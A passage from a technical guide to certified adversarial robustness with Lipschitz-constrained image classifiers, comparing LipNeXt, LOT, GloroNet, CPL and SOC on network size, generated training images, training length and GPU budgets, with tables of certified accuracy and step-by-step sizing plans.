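Computing the exact exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so LipNeXt approximates it with I + A + A²/2 for small steps and uses more terms for larger ones. In the example, the small-step approximation stretches X by only one part in ten million per step, or 0.1% after 10,000 steps. The training code removes the accumulated error at the end of each epoch by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Large networks suit this method because they train best with small learning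 rates, which keep A small.

A second stabiliser, Lookahead, periodically moves the weights back to about halfway along their recent path. Removing either the end-of-epoch correction or Lookahead lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost one percentage point.

LipNeXt uses spatial shifts instead of convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on one channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Suppose a one-row kernel has non-zero weights at both ends. Take two images, each with one bright pixel, placed so that their outputs overlap in exactly one position. The images are at right angles as vectors, but their outputs aren't, and a linear operation that preserves all lengths must preserve right angles. This argument needs an image almost twice as wide as the kernel.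 The published theorem omits that condition and fails without it. For example, on a row of three pixels with wrap-around edges, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve length. LipNeXt is unaffected, because shifts preserve length at any image size.

Each LipNeXt block therefore shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, and the activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10, this design certified 73.2% of test images at 36/255. Certified accuracy fell to 53.6% without shifts and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because shifting them all loses information about position.

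LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern GPUs process much faster than 32-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format on ImageNet and needed 32-bit numbers, and BRONet's complex-number arithmetic prevents it from fully using low precision. On eight H100 GPUs, one ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

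Brau and colleagues warn that with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding made each of 32 blocks stretch distances by 0.1%, the network's constant would be 1.03 and every certified radius would be 3% too large, a small error but one that a deterministic certificate is supposed to rule out.

### Width and depth

A LipNeXt with depth L and width W (the number of channels) has about 2LW² parameters, so doubling the depth doubles its size and doubling the width quadruples it. Hu and colleagues measured how depth and width affect accuracy on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

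| Parameters | Depth 32, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | Width 1,024: 40.5 / 22.9 | Depth 8: 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 million | Width 1,456: 43.5 / 24.5 | Depth 16: 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | Width 2,048: 45.8 / 26.2 | Depth 32: 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | Width 2,896: 48.5 / 28.2 | Depth 64: 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | Width 4,096: 51.7 / 30.0 | Depth 128: 47.5 / 26.8 |

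Each time the parameter count was doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off at a billion parameters. Adding depth helped about as much up to 32 blocks, but going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

They also compared five shapes with a billion parameters each.

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
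|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Certified accuracy was highest at a depth of 32, but it varied by only 1.4 points across a sixteenfold range of depths. The 0.4-point lead over a depth of 64 could be due to chance, since the figures appear to come from single runs.

The two tables also report different certified accuracies for the network with depth 128 and width 2,048, 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 blocks added two percentage points, so depth was still helping. The advice to widen first holds either way, because the network with depth 32 and width 4,096 has the same number of parameters and its certified accuracy is higher than both figures.

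Either way, LipNeXt tolerates far more depth than interval-bound training, where certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers.

### Size against generated images on ImageNet

The table compares the benefit of a much larger network with that of generated images on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

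| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

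The LiResNet paper itself gives that network 86 million parameters, not 51 million.

The billion-parameter LipNeXt, about 12 times BRONet's size, scored 2.7 points more than BRONet without generated images. Generated images raised BRONet's score by 3.1 points, so on these figures a twelvefold increase in size helps about as much as adding generated images.

But the two networks also differ in their layers, loss and optimiser, and those differences could account for the whole 2.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% and a BRONet with 75 million certified 29.0%, so LipNeXt's three-point lead there did not come from being larger. At similar sizes, it led by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues do not report results for a small LipNeXt on full ImageNet or a large one with generated images. Those two runs would separate the effects.

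The comparison between the two LipNeXt models is therefore the cleanest evidence on size. Going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1, and doubled the training time per epoch.

Copied baselines are a problem for Lipschitz networks too. The *LipNeXt* paper lists 26.2% on Tiny ImageNet for an 83-million-parameter LiResNet, a figure it takes from Lai and colleagues. The original LiResNet paper reported 30.6% with 49 million parameters, which is higher than BRONet's 29.0%.

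### Is capacity the limit?

Researchers disagree about whether Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to fit their training data or fit it well but fail to generalise. A team needs a larger network if capacity is the problem and more images if generalisation is.

In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues base their case for underfitting partly on LiResNet. Its gains shrank beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, although at that size it still couldn't overfit CIFAR-10's training images. They suggest that any looseness in the layer bounds compounds with depth until the network is over-regularised. They also cite a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, which shows that fitting data smoothly can take d times as many parameters as fitting it without that restriction, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

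Prach and Lampert tested the claim by trying to make 1-Lipschitz networks overfit. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one for 3,000 epochs, without augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips) and with a loss that penalized narrow margins. The fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but did much worse on the test images. They concluded that capacity "is not the current bottleneck", though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

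Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data each team trained its networks to fit. Prach and Lampert trained a Lipschitz network on only the first 16 principal components, and it certified 97% of its training images without augmentation but only 64% with it. Augmentation gives the network a new version of each image in every epoch, which makes the training data much harder to memorise. A network can therefore seem large enough when trained on 50,000 fixed images but too small when the training set is more varied.

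LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The table gives certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, in per cent.

| Generated images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| No | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Yes | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Yes | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

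Hu and colleagues report that still larger networks overfitted without generated images, though clean accuracy kept rising, but they give no figures for these networks. In the published results, quadrupling the size lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii and raised it by two points at 36/255. With generated images, doubling the size raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

The same pattern appears in the dense-layer experiments. With generated images, the dense layers and their orthogonal versions added 5.6 points to LiResNet on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, the finished network reached 69.2%, 2.3 points above the original LiResNet's 66.9%. The two papers may have used different training settings, but the larger gain with generated images suggests that extra capacity helps more when there are more images to fit.

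So for CIFAR-10 alone, Prach and Lampert are mostly right, and adding generated images should come before enlarging the network. On harder datasets, a larger network helps even without generated images. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt on Tiny ImageNet raised certified accuracy from 32.0% to 35.0% at radius 36/255, and also raised it at both larger radii. Certified accuracy rose at all three radii on CIFAR-100 too.

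Some apparent underfitting may also come from the scale of the scores. *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often prevents networks from producing large margins. Multiplying every score by four also multiplies the constant by four, so the certificates stay the same but the loss changes. With two classes, a margin of 0.35 gives a cross-entropy of 0.53, and multiplying that margin by four lowers the cross-entropy to 0.22. A network with small scores can therefore have a high loss on images it already certifies. Rescaling the scores takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying before adding parameters.

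### Sizing a network in practice

1. **Start with about 64 million parameters.** For LipNeXt, this means a depth of 32 and a width of 1,024. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, add generated images before going further.
2. **Compare certified accuracy on the training and test images.** Use the original training images without augmentation, and the largest radius that matters for the application. Low accuracy on both suggests that the network is too small, the scores are badly scaled or training was too short. High training accuracy with much lower test accuracy calls for more images.
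3. **Widen before deepening.** Multiplying the width by 1.4 doubles the parameters. Keep the depth near 32, since the evidence for going beyond 64 is contradictory.
4. **Look at several radii after each increase.** If clean accuracy rises while certified accuracy falls at the larger radii, as on CIFAR-10 without generated images, the network has outgrown its data.
5. **If a deeper network fails to train, check the gradients.** Very small gradients in the first layers point to an activation or layer that shrinks them. Replace ReLU with MaxMin or a partial absolute value before changing the learning rate.
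6. **Recheck the Lipschitz constant after training.** Compute an upper bound on each final matrix's largest singular value in high precision, and divide the certified radii by the product if it exceeds 1. This catches matrices that have drifted from orthogonality, but not rounding errors in the forward pass.

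## Setting training length and dividing a fixed budget

Interval-bound training on CIFAR-10 usually finishes within 160 to 260 epochs. Lipschitz networks often train for much longer. Altstidl and colleagues used between 200 and 6,000 epochs, and Prach and Lampert usually used 3,000. Whether the extra time helps depends mostly on whether the training data includes generated images. Tripling the usual length added one or two points of certified accuracy with generated images, but very little without them.

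### What more epochs add

Altstidl and colleagues trained LOT for 200, 400 and 600 epochs and GloroNet for 800, 1,600 and 2,400, which is one, two and three times each method's usual length. The table shows certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 36/255. The runs with generated images drew on a pool of five million.

| Network | Original images, 1× | 2× | 3× | With generated images, 1× | 2× | 3× |
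|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers (small) | 63.45 | 63.48 | 63.81 | 65.93 | 67.42 | 68.00 |
| LOT, 20 layers (medium) | 63.38 | 63.93 | 63.63 | 66.95 | 68.17 | 68.66 |
| LOT, 40 layers (large) | 64.53 | 64.47 | 64.39 | 67.47 | 68.66 | 69.05 |
| GloroNet, 6 blocks, 128 channels | 63.44 | 63.79 | 64.14 | 65.57 | 65.98 | 66.34 |
| GloroNet, 12 blocks, 128 channels | 64.33 | 64.68 | 64.79 | 66.14 | 66.62 | 66.85 |
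| GloroNet, 18 blocks, 128 channels | 64.81 | 65.06 | 64.87 | 66.59 | 66.83 | 67.44 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks, 256 channels | 65.09 | 65.16 | 65.21 | 66.80 | 67.28 | 68.12 |

With generated images, tripling the training length added 1.6 to 2.1 points to LOT and 0.7 to 1.3 to GloroNet. Most of LOT's gain came from doubling the length, which added 1.2 to 1.5 points, while the next 200 epochs added 0.4 to 0.6. On the original images alone, the largest gain from tripling was 0.7 points, and the large LOT network got slightly worse.

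Longer training helped about equally with one million and five million generated images, so fewer repeats of each image can't fully explain the benefit. A likelier reason is that generated images nearly close the generalization gap, so most of what the network gains on its training images carries over to new ones. Without generated images, much of the extra training goes into memorising the training set.

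Prach and Lampert found diminishing returns on a fixed training set, which fits this explanation. Their curves flattened even when plotted against the logarithm of the number of epochs. They expected extra computation to help more with more data, and the LOT results support this.

### Images, size and epochs compared

Training the small and large LOT networks for 200 and 600 epochs, with and without generated images, gives eight runs. We can measure the effect of a larger network, longer training or generated images four times each, holding the other two fixed. For example, adding generated images to the small network at 200 epochs raises certified accuracy from 63.45% to 65.93%, a gain of 2.48 points.

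| Change | Gains in the four comparisons (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Adding generated images | Small: 2.48 and 4.19; large: 2.94 and 4.66 | 3.6 |
| 10 layers to 40 | Original images: 1.08 and 0.58; with generated: 1.54 and 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 200 epochs to 600 | Original images: 0.36 and −0.14; with generated: 2.07 and 1.58 | 1.0 |

Extra epochs add about 1.8 points with generated images but 0.1 without them, so the average gain from extra epochs is misleading. Adding generated images should therefore come before training for longer, especially since they don't increase the compute per epoch.

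Altstidl and colleagues' top recommendation is to train longer, because this had the most consistent effect when they trained with generated images. With those images, more epochs added 1.8 points and a larger model added 1.3. Averaged over the eight runs, epochs and model size appear equally useful.

Longer training also improves results more than a larger network does for the same computation. If the computation per LOT epoch is proportional to depth, going from 10 to 40 layers requires four times as much, while tripling the epochs requires three times as much. Each doubling of computation then adds about 1.2 points when used for more epochs and 0.6 when used for a larger network. The small network at 600 epochs beats the large one at 200 by half a point, with three quarters of the computation. The medium network can train for 400 epochs with the same computation as the large one at 200,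 and it certifies 0.7 points more.

In GloroNet, going from the smallest network to the largest gains more than tripling the number of epochs. But the largest network has three times the blocks and twice the channels, so each epoch takes roughly twelve times the arithmetic. Per doubling of computation, training longer again gains more, about 0.7 points compared with 0.4 for enlarging the network.

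All these figures come from single runs, but random variation seems to change them by less than the 0.5 to 1 point that Altstidl and colleagues allow for seeds and settings combined. Certified accuracy levels off at about a million generated images, so the runs with one, five and ten million are nearly repeats of one experiment. Across LOT's nine combinations of model size and training length, the standard deviation among these three runs is 0.14 points. The true variation may be larger, because the three runs may have shared a seed.

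Suppose the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.5 points, a cautious value. Each average effect compares four runs with four others, so its standard error is 0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.35 points. The effects of added images, a larger network and more epochs are then about 10, 3 and 2.7 standard errors, so all three are probably real. More epochs add 1.7 points more with the added images than without them. This difference has a standard error of 0.71 points, so it is 2.4 standard errors from zero. The medium network also supports it, gaining 1.71 points from more epochs with the added images and 0.25 without. The average effects of network size and epochs differ by only 0.1 points, so these runs can't show which is larger.

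### Learning-rate decay and dropout

The smooth schedule that Altstidl and colleagues compared with LOT's original multi-step one is cosine annealing:

rate at epoch t = starting rate × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where T is the planned length of the run. The rate is half its starting value midway through the run, 15% after three quarters, and close to zero at the end.

Cosine annealing's average advantage over the multi-step schedule grew from 0.42 points on the original images to 0.70 with generated ones. With generated images, it raised certified accuracy in all 27 pairs of runs, by 0.23 to 1.12 points. Averaged over sizes and pools, LOT reached 67.9% in 400 epochs with cosine annealing and 67.8% in 600 epochs with the multi-step schedule, so changing the schedule helped about as much as training 50% longer.

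Dropout's effect reverses when the training data includes generated images. The table gives SortNet's certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. For runs with generated images, it uses the best of three pool sizes.

| SortNet | Original images, 3,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs | With generated images, 3,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 39.72 | 39.05 | 41.32 | 40.70 |
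| Without dropout | 37.44 | 36.50 | 41.71 | 41.78 |

On the original images, dropout added 2.3 points at 3,000 epochs and 2.6 at 6,000, but with generated images it lowered certified accuracy slightly.

The effect of training length also depends on dropout. Doubling the epochs lowered SortNet's certified accuracy in every case except with generated images and no dropout, where it barely changed. The ℓ∞-distance net behaves more like the ℓ2 networks than SortNet does. Going from 800 to 1,600 epochs lowered its certified accuracy by 0.25 points on the original images but raised it by 0.55 points with a million generated ones.

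### When to stop

Adversarially trained networks often peak partway through training and then get worse. The Lipschitz networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained declined very little. Their last epoch was always within 0.5 points of the best, so using it loses little. The amount of generated data made no clear difference to this, although the runs with the most epochs between the best and the last used no generated data.

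Severe overfitting takes deliberate effort, as in Prach and Lampert's 3,000-epoch runs without augmentation.

Training can run too long even when its length is planned in advance. SortNet without dropout lost 0.9 points when it trained twice as long on the original images, and going back to the best epoch of the longer run could have recovered at most half a point. The remedy is to shorten the schedule or use generated images.

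Cosine annealing also makes it hard to judge length from a single run. At epoch 200 of a 600-epoch run, the learning rate is still at 75% of its starting value, so accuracy at that point is probably well below what a complete 200-epoch run would reach. A fair test needs two complete runs, one twice as long as the other, with certified accuracy measured on both training and held-out images:

- If both accuracies rise by more than half a point, double the length again.
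- If only training accuracy rises, the network needs more images or stronger regularisation.
- If neither rises, extra epochs have stopped helping, and a larger network or a different layer is the next thing to try.

The half-point threshold is a rule of thumb. It is close to what LOT gained from its last 200 epochs, and confirming a smaller gain would require training with several seeds.

### What a run costs

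Each of Altstidl and colleagues' runs took one to two A100 days, for a total of about 5,000 GPU hours. Three seeds for every configuration would have taken about 15,000. When training takes this much compute, a layer that trains faster can be a better choice than one that does better after unlimited training.

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) gave every network the same training time instead of the same number of epochs. They compared seven types of 1-Lipschitz layer in networks of about 1.6, 6, 25 and 100 million parameters, and trained each for 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100, without generated images. *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) explains that they fixed the time because the training loss falls only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, so training until it stops falling is rarely possible.

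The table shows three of the layers. CPL has a built-in residual connection and needs two convolutions. SOC approximates an orthogonal convolution with the first terms of an infinite series, which takes five convolutions during training. The last three columns give certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Layer | Parameters | Epochs in 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
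|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 25 million | 522 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| CPL | 100 million | 194 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| SOC | 25 million | 201 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| SOC | 100 million | 77 | 46.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| LOT | 1.6 million | 222 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| LOT | 6 million | 68 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| LOT | 25 million | 11 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

CPL, the faster layer, does better than SOC after two hours of training, but SOC is better after ten. The best model size also changes with training time. LOT's 1.6-million-parameter network does better than its 6-million-parameter one at 2 and 10 hours, but worse at 24. Even with 24 hours, the 100-million-parameter network was the best size in only 4 of the 23 combinations of layer and dataset for which it was trained.

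A faster layer isn't always the better choice. AOL, which rescales its weights instead of making them orthogonal, completes almost twice as many epochs as SOC at 25 million parameters, yet it reached only 61.0% in 24 hours. Prach and colleagues think the main factor is how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged, which CPL and SOC both do well. They recommend CPL overall, and SOC when computation is plentiful.

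LOT slows down so sharply because it has to make its weights orthogonal at every training step. For a layer with c channels, t Newton steps and a batch of b images, orthogonalizing the weights takes roughly 4ct/b times as much arithmetic as applying the layer. With 128 channels, 10 Newton steps and 256 images, it takes 20 times as much.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also notes that Lipschitz layers in general enforce their constraint once per weight update, so larger batches spread the extra computation over more images. This should help LOT much more than SOC, whose extra convolutions run on every image. But larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, so the learning rate needs retuning.

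The comparison is a limited guide to current networks. It predates BRONet and LipNeXt. The team also chose the learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and reused them for the longer ones, so these settings may not suit every layer. Brau and colleagues still refer readers to the comparison in 2026, but decline to rank layers themselves because the choice depends on memory, computation, architecture and radius.

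### A small budget: three days on one A100

Suppose a team has 72 GPU hours and wants the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. CPL with 25 million parameters is a sensible choice, since the 100-million version was only 0.1 points better after 24 hours. The team can draw 70% of each batch from a million generated images that already exist, so generating them takes none of the 72 hours.

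1. **Tune for 32 hours.** Run 16 two-hour trials with different learning rates and weight decays, as Prach and colleagues did. Include the generated images, and choose by certified accuracy on 5,000 held-out original images.
2. **Check the winner for 10 hours.** This allows about 2,600 epochs. Confirm that training stays stable and measure the generalization gap.
3. **Train the final network for 24 hours.** This allows about 6,300 epochs. Put the 5,000 held-out images back first.
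4. **Keep 6 hours in reserve.** CPL's weights sometimes became invalid during long runs, and Prach and colleagues had to restart those runs with new seeds.

Putting the held-out images back into the training set could help. If doubling the real images adds five points, training on 45,000 instead of 50,000 loses about 0.8 points. The loss is probably smaller when generated images are also used. A team that can't retrain from scratch could add the held-out images at the end and fine-tune, as *LiST* does after fixing its Lipschitz constant.

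CPL reached 65.1% in 24 hours without generated images. If generated images help CPL as much as they helped LOT, the plan should reach about 68% to 70%, but the gain may not transfer from LOT to CPL. With only one final run, the team also couldn't claim that its network beats another by one percentage point.

### A large budget: 5,000 GPU hours

With as much computation as Altstidl and colleagues used, a team can measure whether its own network gains more from extra epochs or extra parameters, then spend most of the budget on whichever helps more. The plan below starts from a network of about 64 million parameters and uses generated images throughout. It assumes that one full-length run takes 48 A100 hours, and that doubling either the epochs or the parameters doubles the time. The second assumption would be badly wrong for LOT, so the plan requires a layer that stays efficient as it grows.

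| Step | Runs × hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the learning rate, weight decay and loss offset at half length | 16 × 24 | 384 |
| Base network | 3 × 48 | 144 |
| Twice the epochs | 3 × 96 | 288 |
| Twice the parameters | 3 × 96 | 288 |
| Twice the epochs and parameters | 3 × 192 | 576 |
| Final network | 3 × 768 | 2,304 |
| Reserve for failed runs and retuning | – | 1,016 |

The twelve runs in the middle repeat the LOT comparison with three seeds each, using the same amount of compute whether it goes to more epochs or more parameters. All twelve should use the same held-out images. The final runs can train on every image, because the settings are fixed by then.

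Each final run has 16 times the base network's computation, enough to double epochs or parameters four times in total. If the two help about equally, the team could double each twice, which gives 256 million parameters and four times the epochs. If epochs help clearly more, the team could double epochs three times and parameters once. If parameters help clearly more, it could double parameters three times and epochs once, which gives 512 million parameters. Hu and colleagues still saw gains at that size on CIFAR-10 with generated images.

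If neither doubling adds half a point, the team shouldn't start the final runs. Trying a different layer, better generated images or looser regularisation would be a better use of the remaining 3,300 hours.
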